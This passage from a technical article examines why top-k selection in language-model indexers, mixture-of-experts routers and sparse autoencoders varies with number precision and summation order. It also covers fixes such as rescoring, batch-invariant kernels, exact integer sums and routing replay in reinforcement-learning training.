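| Peak memory | 1.58 GB | 1.07 GB |

The fp16 program was 1.22 times as fast. This is a smaller gain than DeepSeek's because the time includes calculating the scores as well as selecting from them.

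Jaber and Jaber call this a test of "score accumulation", but the program adds up the heads in fp32 and rounds only the final score. Rounding at that point can create ties but can't reverse the order of two scores, so the changes must come from ties. They were small, with the worst row losing 3 of its 512 entries and a typical affected row losing about one.

However, the 91.82% is slightly inflated by rows where the program had no choice to make. Each compressed entry covers four tokens, so for the first eighth of the text there are at most 512 entries and the program selects them all. About 9% of the remaining rows were imperfect. With bf16, which is coarser than fp16, many more rows would probably have changed.

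A program could reduce these ties without using more memory by subtracting a constant from every score in fp32 before rounding to bf16. Floating-point values are closest together near zero, so the constant should be close to the score at the selection boundary. For example, bf16 values are 0.25 apart near 33, but subtracting 32 moves that score to 1, where they are 0.0078 apart. Every program would have to use the same constant, since a different one would create different ties.

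Kernels can also save time without discarding any bits. NVIDIA's radix-select kernel starts with a coarse pass over 16 bits of each fp32 score. Once fewer than 2,048 candidates are still undecided, it ranks them exactly.

Storing fp32 scores helps only if the kernel uses their full precision. Xia and colleagues found that SGLang's top-k kernel for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sometimes doesn't. The kernel groups the scores into bins, copies the bin containing the k-th score into a 4,096-entry buffer, and sorts the buffer exactly. If the bin holds more entries than the buffer can, the kernel drops the rest without reporting an error, which starts to happen at 512,000 tokens. At 992,000 tokens, an average of 4.3 of the 512 selected entries (0.85%) were wrong, a larger loss than DeepSeek reports from switching to bf16.

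Replacing that kernel with PyTorch's exact `topk` had no clear effect on the model's scores on five benchmarks, but it increased the average time per token from 69.9 to 88.0 milliseconds with 861 concurrent requests, and from 30.5 to 33.2 milliseconds with 128. Users who only care about task accuracy may reasonably prefer the faster kernel, but exact agreement with another program is unlikely with that kernel.

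### Low-precision inputs and rescoring

An indexer can save the most memory on its inputs. For every token that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next generates, its indexer reads a key for every earlier block of text. At a million tokens, these keys take up about 397 MiB per request in the model's native fp8 format, and would take up roughly 1.5 GiB in fp32.

Storing keys below their native precision saves more memory but changes many selections. Xia and colleagues made an fp4 copy of Qwen's keys, reducing each key from 132 bytes to 68. At 992,000 tokens, selecting the top 512 from this copy gave a recall of 84.0%, so about 82 of the 512 entries were wrong. In DeepSeek-V4, rounding the finished scores to bf16 changed one or two entries. This isn't a controlled comparison because the models and formats differ, but the larger change with fp4 keys fits the theory, since errors in the inputs can reverse the order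 of scores as well as create ties.

Most of the lost entries were still close to the boundary. When Xia and colleagues took the best 1,280 entries from the fp4 copy, recalculated their scores from the native keys, and selected the top 512 of those, recall rose to 99.6%.

This remedy, called rescoring, works for any selector:

1. Score every candidate with a fast, coarse method.
2. Keep the best M, where M is larger than k.
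3. Recalculate the scores of those M with the original inputs and arithmetic.
4. Select the top k from the recalculated scores.

If the M candidates include every native winner, the result matches a full native selection except for ties, even if the coarse scores put the winners in the wrong order. Here, the program recalculates only about 0.5% of the 248,000 scores.

If the coarse error has a known limit, the program can guarantee that it misses no native winner. Suppose every coarse score is within e of its native score, and let T be the k-th highest coarse score. At least k candidates have a coarse score of T or more, so the k-th highest native score is at least T − e. Every native winner therefore has a native score of at least T − e and a coarse score of at least T − 2e, so it is enough to rescore the candidates with a coarse score of at least T − 2e.

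Suppose the eight scores from the earlier examples, 9, 13, 6, 9, 2, 9, 11 and 4, are coarse scores with an error of at most 1. With k = 4, T is 9, so the program has to rescore the five candidates with coarse scores of 7 or more. Candidate 2, with a coarse score of 6, can be skipped because its native score is at most 7, while the top four must all have native scores of at least 8.

Xia and colleagues don't use such a guarantee. They choose M by measuring recall on test documents, so their program can occasionally miss a winner. Their finished system, Twindex, uses even smaller keys than the fp4 copy, and its results show how much depends on rescoring:

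| Model | Recall without rescoring | Recall with rescoring | Speed gained by skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 69.9% | 94.9% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 70.9% | 99.4% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 12% |

Rescoring adds little overhead for the first two models, and its benefit justifies the overhead for the third. It also requires keeping the native keys. Twindex stores them in main memory and keeps recently used ones in a GPU buffer, which helps because about half of the candidates at each step were also candidates at the previous one. Without the buffer, throughput falls by 19% on Qwen, 4% on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 45% on GLM-5.2.

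The entries that Twindex misses on Qwen tend to matter little. Although 5% of its selected entries differ from the native ones, its selections receive 99.87% as much of the main attention's weight. This is good evidence that the system preserves quality, but its selections would still fail a test for exact agreement.

Rescoring also makes it easier for two programs to agree. They can use different coarse methods and still select the same set, as long as both find all the native winners, calculate the final scores identically and break ties by the same rule. Because so few candidates reach the last step, a program could also use more careful arithmetic there than would be practical for the whole text.

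Lower precision doesn't always save time, however. Ahmad and Yun (2026), in *SpotAttention*, trained small selectors for existing models, then compressed the selectors' keys to 4 bits without retraining. For Qwen3-8B with 128,000 tokens of text, the results on an NVIDIA B200 GPU were:

| Format of the keys | Memory for the keys | Selector time per token |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 4.50 GiB | 1.55 ms |
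| int4 (4-bit integers) | 1.27 GiB | 1.91 ms |
| fp4 | 1.20 GiB | 2.51 ms |

The kernel has to unpack the 4-bit numbers before using them, and this took more time than reading less data saved. Generation slowed from 70 to 58 tokens per second with fp4 and stayed at 70 with int4. Twindex avoids the unpacking by using GPU instructions that multiply fp4 numbers directly.

Ahmad and Yun found no loss of accuracy with selector keys compressed to 4 bits, but they measured benchmark scores rather than recall, so their results don't show that the model still selects the same entries. Their selectors can also keep a large share of the text, up to half of it in the speed tests, so a few changed entries near the boundary are less likely to affect an answer.

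### Choosing a format for sparse autoencoders

The same reasoning applies to top-k sparse autoencoders, which are between routers and long-context indexers in size. An encoder with 131,072 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers has 537 million weights, which take up 1.1 GB in bf16 and 2.1 GB in fp32. The extra memory is significant, but it doesn't grow with the length of the text, and researchers who analyse saved activations often care less about speed than people serving a model do.

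The encoder should subtract its offset from the activation in fp32, because the difference is an input to the score and rounding it to bf16 can reverse the order of two features. Saving the activations in bf16 also loses precision, which an fp32 encoder can't recover. Two people who want the same features need to start from the same saved activations.

If a full fp32 encoder is too slow, rescoring would work well. This means scoring all 131,072 features in bf16, keeping the best 256, and recalculating only those in fp32. The second step needs about a million multiplications, or 0.2% of the first. With k in the tens, 256 candidates should be more than enough, but the researcher would still have to check on some of the data how many of the full fp32 encoder's top k are among them.

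## How can scores be made independent of the order of summation?

Engineers can either make every program add in the same order or use numbers that add up exactly, so that the order has no effect. In published tests, fixing the order has left running time almost unchanged in some cases and made it 2.4 times as long in others, largely because some fixed-order kernels are much better tuned than others. Exact sums can be used in an indexer with fp4 inputs without slowing it down, but few sums in a model meet the conditions for this. Applying either method to the selector alone isn't enough, because its inputs already differ between programs.

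### Why the order changes

Floating-point totals depend on the reduction order, and GPU kernels choose that order to keep the hardware busy. Consider a router with 256 experts and 7,168 inputs on a GPU with 132 multiprocessors, each of which computes scores for up to 128 tokens and 128 experts at a time. A batch of 8,192 tokens makes 128 such tiles, so nearly every multiprocessor has one and can add up all 7,168 products of a score by itself. A single token makes two tiles, which would leave 130 multiprocessors idle. Kernels avoid this with split-k, which cuts each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different multiprocessors, and adds the partial totals at the end. (The k in this name is the length of the sum, which has nothing to do with the k in top-k.)

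Splitting a sum can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores, in the same way as the three-term sums in the first section. Small terms that are lost to rounding when a kernel adds them one at a time to a large total can still change that total if the kernel adds them together first.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines which operations behave this way. NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS uses the same summation order for every row in all batches of a given size, but it may change the order when the size changes. A token's result can therefore depend on how many other tokens are in the batch, but not on what they are. Users can't control that number on a shared server. The standard normalization kernels, which sum the squares of an activation's entries, have the same problem.

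When a model generates one token for one user, the attention kernel has a single query and many earlier positions to read, so it splits the sum over those positions between multiprocessors and combines the partial results. With many users, each multiprocessor can process a whole text instead.

Atomic additions are a more obvious possible cause of variation. The atomic counters in top-k kernels add whole numbers, so their totals don't depend on order. But a kernel can also let threads add floating-point numbers to a shared total in whatever order they arrive, and then the result can change even if the batch doesn't. This is mostly a problem in training. According to Thinking Machines' post, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, a model's forward pass usually contains no atomic additions. The backward pass, which computes the updates to the weights, often does. In sparse attention, for instance,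 many queries may select the same earlier position, and each adds its own contribution to that position's gradient.

Using several GPUs introduces more sums. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) examines the usual ways of dividing a model between them. Giving each GPU whole layers changes nothing, as long as values are passed between GPUs in a fixed number format. Tensor parallelism changes the order of summation because each GPU computes part of every sum. Spreading experts over GPUs also changes the order if the program adds up their outputs GPU by GPU.

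The order of summation also depends on how the GPUs combine their partial totals. A common method, the ring, cuts the data into chunks and starts summing each chunk at a different GPU. With three GPUs, one chunk is summed as (A + B) + C and the next as (B + C) + A, and these two orders can give results that differ in the last bit. Moving a token to another place in the batch can put it in a different chunk and so change its total.

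Two kernels may also use different algorithms for the same formula. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a list of positions. Programs usually process the text in parallel chunks when training or reading a prompt, but update the summary token by token when generating. The two methods would give the same result in exact arithmetic, but Jiang measured differences of up to 0.25 in a layer's output.

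### Fixing the order

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each token's terms in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines described such kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization in September 2025. It sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with the default kernels, but 1,000 identical answers with the batch-invariant ones.

The simplest way to fix the order is never to split a sum, but this leaves much of the GPU idle when the batch is small. A kernel can split a sum and still keep the order fixed if the pieces don't depend on the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, fixes the size of the pieces in attention. With pieces of 2,048 positions, a text of 10,000 positions is always split into five, whether it is alone in the batch or one of a hundred.

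*DeepSeek-V4* instead uses two attention kernels that add in exactly the same order. The main kernel gives each text to a single multiprocessor, which works well until the last round. With 140 texts and 132 multiprocessors, for example, the second round has only eight texts and leaves 124 multiprocessors idle. The second kernel handles that last round by spreading each text over several multiprocessors. If the main kernel already works in pieces, they can compute the pieces at once and then combine them in the original sequence. The multiprocessors exchange partial results through fast on-chip memory, and DeepSeek describes the remaining overhead as "negligible".

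DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix multiplication library and stopped using split-k in most cases. It reports that, with other optimizations, its kernels match or beat ordinary split-k in most major scenarios. One multiplication in the model has only 24 outputs per token, too few to keep a GPU busy without splitting, so DeepSeek still splits it. Each piece writes its partial sum to a separate place in memory, and a second kernel adds these sums in a fixed order, which gives the same bits on every run. The result is also batch-invariant only if the number of pieces doesn't change with the batch.

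The same idea removes atomic additions from the backward pass. Each multiprocessor adds its gradients to its own buffer, and the program then sums the buffers in a fixed order. When several GPUs send expert results to one destination, DeepSeek determines the token order beforehand and gives each sender its own buffer, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

None of this helps if the number of GPUs changes, because the pieces change with it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues solved this with Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which fix the whole pattern of additions in advance. Jiang uses a similar scheme. Suppose a kernel always divides a sum into eight pieces, p1 to p8, and always combines them as

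((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))

One GPU can do all of this. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets, and with four, each computes one pair. The seven additions are the same every time, so the total is too. Three GPUs wouldn't fit this pattern, and Jiang's program won't run with a GPU count for which the match hasn't been proven. The program adds the experts' outputs in the order the router ranked them, so the sum doesn't depend on which GPU holds which expert.

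A weaker guarantee can be enough for repeating a training job. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists the settings for exact reruns with vLLM and the training program Megatron, and one of them makes the GPUs combine their totals with the ring method. The ring method's result depends on a token's place in the batch, but a rerun has the same batches in the same order, and fixing the method prevents the software from switching to another.

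### What a fixed order costs

Publications report the slowdown as lost throughput, extra time or a multiple, which makes the figures look more different than they are. The table converts them all to the time needed for the same work, with the default mode set to 1.

| Measurement | Hardware and workload | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B in vLLM | 1.62 |
| SGLang's developers, September 2025 | Average over their tests | 1.34 |
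| vLLM with the training program TorchTitan, November 2025 | Reinforcement learning, Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4 |
| SGLang, tested by Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 PCIe, generating for 11 requests | 2.24 |
| The same | Eight offline workloads of 4,096 requests each | 1.32 to 1.56 |
| Jiang, August 2026 (vLLM with Megatron) | Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s | 1.25 |
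| DeepSeek-V4's attention kernels | Not stated | "Negligible" |

The first two figures, slowdowns of 61.5% and 34.35%, both come from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The 2.4 comes from vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, which describes an early version that its developers expected to become faster. In Jiang's result, the most recent for vLLM, generating text took 31% longer and updating the model took 19% longer, for an overall slowdown of 25%.

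People often quote a higher figure for SGLang. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic mode lowers the throughput of Llama-3 models on H100 GPUs by up to 52%, citing the conference version of *LLM-42*. The January 2026 version of *LLM-42* gives 56%, from a small and rather harsh test. SGLang was generating 845 tokens per second for ten requests. Adding an ordinary eleventh request raised this to 931, but adding one that needed deterministic output instead lowered it to about 415, because the whole batch had to switch to slower kernels. In larger offline jobs, Gond and colleagues measured losses of 24 to 36%, which is a better guide for anyone rerunning an experiment. All of these tests used a 2025 version of SGLang, so they may overstate the slowdown today.

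Much of the slowdown seems to come from kernels that aren't fully optimized, rather than from the fixed order itself. In the same paper, cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second on one of Llama's matrix multiplications, while Thinking Machines' kernel reached 194. The slower kernel didn't use split-k, but it also lacked several unrelated techniques for recent NVIDIA GPUs. Similarly, one of SGLang's batch-invariant normalization routines was up to seven times slower than the default because it ran as a series of separate Python operations. DeepSeek's description of its own kernels supports this reading, but it doesn't include timings. Few other teams have the resources to rewrite every kernel for their model and hardware.

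Linear attention is harder because its fast algorithms for training and generation are different. Using the token-by-token method everywhere makes these layers more than four times slower in training and prompt reading. Jiang instead computes the running summary at the start of each chunk, then processes all the chunks at once with the token-by-token method. With this change, the layers take 38 to 67% longer than the default, depending on the stage.

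Gond and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by using a fixed summation order only to check tokens after they are generated. Their program generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then replays them in a batch of fixed size, such as 64 tokens from each of eight requests. Since the kernels use one order per batch size, the replay gives the same answer every time. If a generated token differs from the replay's, the program discards it and everything after it, and continues from there. When one request out of eleven needed deterministic output, the program generated 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary mode. Even when every request needed it, the program redid at most 11% of tokens.

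The replay also overwrites the stored keys and values, so later tokens are computed from the replay's values. Selection logs should therefore record the selections made in the replay. But the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, which has no router. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the number of tokens that reach a given expert varies even if the total is fixed, so the expert kernels might still change their summation order. The method would need testing on mixture-of-experts models before anyone relied on it for routing.

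### Sums that come out the same in any order

If no addition ever rounds, the order can't matter. Li proves that this is true of a large part of the indexer in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that DeepInfer-Mac runs on a laptop (with its packed keys for breaking ties). Each query and key there has 128 numbers in fp4. They come in four blocks of 32, and each block has a scale, a power of two that multiplies all its values. The proof shows that the dot product is really a sum of whole numbers that are small enough for fp32:

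1. An fp4 value has a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each of these is a whole number of halves, from 0 to 12. The product of two values is therefore a whole number of quarters, at most 144.
2. Let σ(b) be the query's scale times the key's scale in block b. A product in that block, including its scales, is a whole number of at most 144 in magnitude, multiplied by σ(b)/4.
3. Take the smallest of the four σ(b) and divide it by 4. Call this the unit. All the scales are powers of two, so each σ(b) is a whole multiple of the smallest one. Every product is then a whole number of units, and so is any sum of products.
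4. Suppose the largest σ(b) is at most 512 times the smallest. No product can then exceed 144 × 512 = 73,728 units, and 128 of them can't exceed 9,437,184. This is below 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.
5. With its 24 significant bits, fp32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. Multiplying by the unit, a power of two, only changes the exponent. So every partial sum is exact, whichever products have been added so far.

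For example, suppose one block has σ = 1 and another has σ = 8, which makes the unit 1/4. In the first block, 1.5 × 3 × 1 = 4.5, or 18 units. In the second, 6 × 6 × 8 = 288, or 1,152 units. Their sum is 1,170 units, or 292.5, with no rounding.

This works whatever causes the order to vary. A kernel can split the sum, spread it over GPUs or even use atomic additions, and still get the true total.

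The proof requires that the scales stay within the factor of 512, that the unit be no smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ (below which fp32 starts to lose digits), and that no sum overflow. A block of activations very close to zero could break the second condition. On the inputs that Li captured from a 32,000-token prompt, the scales ranged from about 2⁻⁸ to 2⁴. That is far from the limits of fp32, but it doesn't guarantee the first condition. Two scales from this range can multiply to anything from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁸, so the blocks of a single dot product could in principle differ by more than a factor of 512. Li's program doesn't yet check for this and switch to a slower method.

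Li compared a bf16 multiplication that adds in fp32 with the reference calculation, which uses fp32 throughout, and all 1.078 billion scores matched. Both methods round the result to bf16, which could hide a small error, since only about one in 65,000 changes to the last bit of an fp32 number would also change its bf16 value. But if the sums had routinely been off in the last bit, about 16,000 scores should still have differed. The bf16 multiplication was also 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the reference calculation.

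The hardware also has to add in true fp32. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, found errors that suggest the matrix units in NVIDIA's H100 and H200 cut off low bits as they add, instead of rounding to the nearest value. This would be harmless if the units kept all 24 bits, because an exact sum would lose nothing, but the proof fails if they keep fewer. Li tested Apple's kernels, so anyone moving the method to an NVIDIA GPU should repeat the comparison there.

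The proof also covers only the dot product. An indexer then weights each head's result and adds up the heads. Those terms no longer share a convenient unit, so their sum can be rounded. In an indexer the size of DeepSeek-V4's, exact dot products would leave only 64 terms whose order matters, instead of 8,192. Li's kernel assigns each query-key pair to one thread, which goes through the heads in sequence. If every program did this in the same sequence, the same inputs would give scores that agree to the last bit.

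The argument does not hold for fp8 inputs. In the E4M3 variant, the smallest positive value is 2⁻⁹ and the largest is 448, so a single product can be more than 2³⁵ times the unit (2⁻¹⁸). An indexer with fp8 keys, like that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, needs a fixed summation order instead.

### Running the whole model in integers

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference*, extends the idea to everything a model computes. Karim's program, tritify, converts each weight once to an integer with about 19 bits, plus a shared scale for the whole matrix. It then adds up products in 64-bit or 128-bit integers, which are large enough to hold the exact total. The program looks up exponentials in a table and computes square roots with an integer method, because floating-point versions of these functions can give different results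 on different machines. Routers compare integer scores and break ties by index.

Integers alone aren't enough, as Karim acknowledges. The program also has to specify the width of every number and how to round when it rescales one. With these rules fixed, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced identical output bits on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server chip. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, produced the same bits at each of its 46 layers whether Karim ran it on one machine or split it across three.

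For mixture-of-experts models, this makes the routing trace, which records the experts each token used, reproducible. Tritify can write out the trace without affecting the calculation, and another machine with the same weights, input and settings will produce the same one. An ordinary floating-point program would need a fixed summation order in every kernel for its traces to be reproducible in this way.

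However, the trace doesn't always match the original model's. Karim compared the integer version with an fp32 reference on a 32-token probe. In OLMoE, 508 of 512 router decisions picked the same set of experts. In the first 16 layers of GLM-4.5-Air, 448 of 480 did, so about one in 15 changed. Karim attributes these changes to near-ties. The probe is very short, and for GLM it covers only about a third of the layers.

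A wrong setting reduced agreement with the reference far more than using integers did. Normalization layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and an early build used 0.000001 for OLMoE where the reference used 0.00001. Only 45.5% of router decisions matched the reference until Karim corrected the constant.

The main drawback is low speed, and Karim claims no advantage over floating-point programs. Tritify needed 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B model, even after optimizations that made it almost 12 times faster. The three machines running GLM-4.5-Air took over ten minutes to produce a seven-token answer. The small model's weights also take up 1.25 times as much space as in bf16. On GPUs, Karim has shown identical results only for a single matrix multiplication.

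The guarantee also depends on which tokens are processed together, because Tritify sets the scale for activations from the largest value in the group. Suppose one token's largest activation is 10 and another's is 100. If they share a scale, the first token gets steps ten times coarser than it would alone. Its activations can then round to different integers, which can change its result even though the integer sums are still exact. Karim therefore limits the claim to runs that process the tokens in the same groups. Giving each token its own scale should remove this dependence.

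### Why fixing the selector alone is not enough

An exact sum is correct for the inputs it receives. If two programs round differently in earlier layers, their selectors receive different inputs and can produce different scores, even though both sums are exact.

Exact addition in the router doesn't guarantee the same selection if the router's inputs differ. Suppose a router picks one of two experts, with weights (0, 1) for expert 1 and (1, 0) for expert 2. Two programs run this router, and both add exactly and break ties by the smaller index. In one program, the activation from the layer below is (0.50390625, 0.5), so expert 2 wins by 0.50390625 to 0.5. In the other, the first number is one bf16 step lower, so the activation is (0.5, 0.5), the scores tie, and expert 1 wins.

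More generally, let a and b be the candidates on either side of the boundary, with weight vectors w(a) and w(b), and let x be the activation. Candidate a's lead is

(w(a) − w(b)) · x

If another program's activation is x + δ, candidate a's lead over b changes by (w(a) − w(b)) · δ. Candidate b overtakes a when this change is negative and its magnitude exceeds the original lead. The formula does not depend on the summation order inside the selector.

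Gu and colleagues measured how much of this a more precise router can prevent. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with 41 of each layer's 128 experts on the GPU and 87 on the CPU, and introduced rounding-level differences in the outputs of the CPU experts. With nothing else changed, 15.8% of router decisions picked a different expert. Replacing the bf16 router with an fp32 one lowered this to 13.5%. The more precise router therefore prevented only about a seventh of the changes, and the rest came from differences in its inputs.

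This affects people who run large models on a single GPU, because the programs they use calculate at startup how many experts fit in GPU memory. When Gu and colleagues had another process occupy 4 GiB of that memory, llama.cpp moved more experts to the CPU, and only 3 of 16 mathematics problems produced the same first 2,048 tokens as before. Restarting without the other process restored all 16 original outputs. The program is deterministic, but its output depends on what else is running on the machine.

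Gu and colleagues fixed this by making the GPU reproduce the CPU's arithmetic. The CPU's instruction multiplies numbers in pairs and adds the second product of each pair before the first, so the GPU kernel uses the same order and the same rounding after each step. For the activation function, the CPU uses an approximation that no GPU instruction reproduces. But a bf16 input has only 65,536 possible values, so they stored the CPU's result for each in a table. With these changes, all 160 test outputs stayed identical when experts moved between the two devices, and the speed was within 3% of a version that used ordinary GPU arithmetic. The slowdown would probably be larger for models that run entirely on GPUs, since here the GPU spent much of its time waiting for the CPU.

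Two different programs need the same kind of agreement for every layer. Jiang's system requires both to declare, for each operation, which kernel they use, the format they add in and how they split the sum. Each program condenses its list into a short code, and different codes mean that the calculations differ. The system doesn't cover sparse attention yet, so it can't help with indexers. vLLM (2026) announced in November that it had aligned generation and training bit for bit for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has an indexer.

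Fixing the order of the selector's own sum is enough when the inputs are identical, as when two top-k sparse autoencoders read the same saved activations. If both autoencoders also add in the same order and break ties by the same rule, they will select the same features, regardless of how earlier layers computed those activations.

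## What did a deterministic selector change in real training runs?

GLM-5's developers found that reinforcement learning collapsed within a few steps when the model's indexer used certain non-deterministic top-k kernels, and was stable with `torch.topk`. They attribute the stability to determinism, but published no comparison that isolates it from the other differences between the kernels. There is stronger evidence for another remedy, which records the experts chosen during text generation and reuses them in training. Recording an indexer's choices the same way can take hundreds of times more storage, and engineers who trained DeepSeek-V4.1 found this unnecessary.

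### Why training runs the model twice

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually, a generation engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, writes the answers, and a separate training engine, such as Megatron, runs the model over the finished text to compute the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. Both engines have the same weights, but they use different kernels and batch sizes, and often different number formats.

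If the generation and training engines select different candidates, the gradient is computed for a different model from the one that generated the answer. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system built on SGLang, gives an example in which the generation engine sends a token to experts 2 and 7 while the training engine picks 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8 instead of expert 7, even though the generation engine used expert 7. An indexer flip has a similar effect, because the training engine calculates the token's probability from positions that the generation engine never read. The updated model generates the next batch of answers, so the errors can build up.

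For each token, the mismatch shows up in the ratio

ρ = probability in the training engine / probability in the generation engine

which would be exactly 1 if the engines agreed. Many systems use ρ to limit the damage. Truncated importance sampling multiplies a token's contribution to the loss by ρ, typically capped at 2. GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, which also multiplies by ρ but drops the token entirely if ρ is below 0.5 or above 2.

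### GLM-5's finding

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model whose indexer selects 2,048 positions. SGLang's CUDA kernel for this selection is non-deterministic. GLM-5's developers found that `torch.topk` was slightly slower but gave more consistent output and brought "substantial RL gains". Non-deterministic kernels, including ones written in CUDA or TileLang, caused a drastic loss of performance after only a few steps.

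Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also dropped sharply. After such a drop, the model writes nearly the same answer every time and explores few alternatives.

The developers therefore made `torch.topk` the default in their training engine for every stage of reinforcement learning. They also froze the indexer's weights by default to speed up training and prevent unstable learning in the indexer.

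The change of kernel plausibly helped, since a collapse within a few steps is hard to miss and the developers had good reason to avoid a slower kernel. But there is no ablation table showing the effect of each change separately, so the claim that a deterministic operator "effectively resolves" the mismatch between the engines rests on a short description.

### Why determinism may not be the reason

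A deterministic kernel in the training engine can't make its scores match the generation engine's. THUDM's *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, a recipe from the Tsinghua group behind GLM-5's training framework, uses bf16 weights for training and fp8 weights for generation, so the indexers receive different inputs and produce different scores before either engine selects anything. Sorting each engine's scores perfectly would not remove the resulting differences in selection.

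The engines may not break ties the same way either. `torch.topk` has no documented tie-breaking rule, so any repeatability came from the version the developers had installed. For generation, SGLang's guide to running GLM-5 keeps the library's own kernel as the default and warns that the alternatives aren't fully validated for this model.

Ties also look too rare to cause a collapse if the scores are in fp32. *LiteTopK* found first-layer scores in GLM-5.2 concentrated between 25 and 35, a range that contains about 4.5 million fp32 values. If 200,000 positions were spread evenly over that range, the score at the boundary would have an exact duplicate only about 4% of the time. Such a tie would usually affect just one of the 2,048 selected positions. Ties would matter much more if a kernel compared scores in bf16, or if other layers had many scores of zero.

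Several explanations remain:

- **The training engine may have disagreed with itself.** Training engines often process the same text more than once, for example to recompute activations that they discarded to save memory. If the second pass selects different positions, the gradient no longer matches the loss. `torch.topk` could fix this without bringing the engines any closer together.
- **The faster kernels may have been inexact.** Xia and colleagues found that one of SGLang's top-k kernels silently drops candidates when a buffer overflows. If thread timing determines which ones it drops, the selected set can vary even without ties. `torch.topk` would then help because it is exact.
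- **The output order may have varied.** `torch.topk` normally lists its selections from highest to lowest, while many faster kernels list them in order of arrival. The resulting rounding differences can flip an expert in a later layer.
- **The indexer may have been learning.** If the failed runs trained the indexer and the stable ones froze it, freezing could explain part of the difference.

An inexact kernel is perhaps the most likely cause, because it would explain both the varying output and the size of the damage, but no published test confirms this.

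### An experiment that would settle it

An engineer could answer part of this question without training a model. They could take one checkpoint and a fixed set of texts well over 2,048 tokens long, record the sets SGLang selects, and run the training engine over the texts twice with each kernel. Recall between the training engine's two passes with the same kernel would measure repeatability, and recall against SGLang's sets would measure agreement between the engines. If `torch.topk` improved only repeatability, it would not have resolved the mismatch between the engines.

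Short training runs could then test the causes separately, with several random seeds each and the indexer frozen throughout:

| Selection in the training engine | What the run tests |
|---|---|
| Original fast kernel | Whether the collapse recurs |
| Fast kernel, with the first pass's selection reused in later passes | Disagreement between training passes |
| `torch.topk`, with the candidates shuffled before each call | Random choices among ties |
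| `torch.topk`, with its output list shuffled | Varying output order |
| SGLang's recorded selection | Disagreement between the engines |

If training stayed stable using `torch.topk` with shuffled candidates, random tie-breaking would not be the cause of the reported collapse. The runs could be short, since that collapse took only a few steps.

### Replaying the experts

For routers, engineers can remove the disagreement directly. Ma and colleagues, who found that about 10% of router decisions differed, turned their test of reusing SGLang's experts in Megatron into a training method, Rollout Routing Replay. The training engine takes the recorded experts but still calculates their weights from its own scores:

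g(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

Here s(i) is the training engine's score for expert i, and the sum covers only the recorded experts. Suppose the training engine scores experts 0 to 3 at 1.5, 1.0020, 1.0035 and 0.5. With k = 2, it would pick experts 0 and 2 on its own, but if the record lists experts 0 and 1, it uses those, with weights of 62% and 38%. The router can still learn because the weights come from the training engine's own scores.

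Replay reduced the share of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two from 254 per million to 6 per million in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In three other models, the share fell by a factor of between 10 and 90. The effect on training was large:

| Model and task | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | No correction | 62.2 | Step 60 |
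| | Truncated importance sampling | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| | Replay | 71.8 | None in 180 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base, mathematics | No correction | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| | Truncated importance sampling | 69.2 | None in 180 steps |
| | Replay | 70.7 | None in 180 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | No correction | 31.8 | Step 90 |
| | Replay | 38.6 | None in 180 steps |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | No correction | 23.6 | Step 100 |
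| | Replay | 26.4 | None in 250 steps |

These results are much better evidence than GLM-5's, because each comparison changes a named method and replay helps across models and tasks. But replay isn't always necessary, since importance sampling alone also kept the base model stable. Combining the two gave slightly lower scores than replay alone. Replay made each training step about 3% longer.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether freezing the router would prevent collapse, but the base model still collapsed at around step 120, compared with step 105 with a trainable router. A frozen router can still pick different experts in the two engines because its inputs differ.

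An older form of replay records the experts selected in the training engine's earlier pass. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that this form corrects for weight updates between passes, while recording from the generation engine also corrects for differences between the engines.

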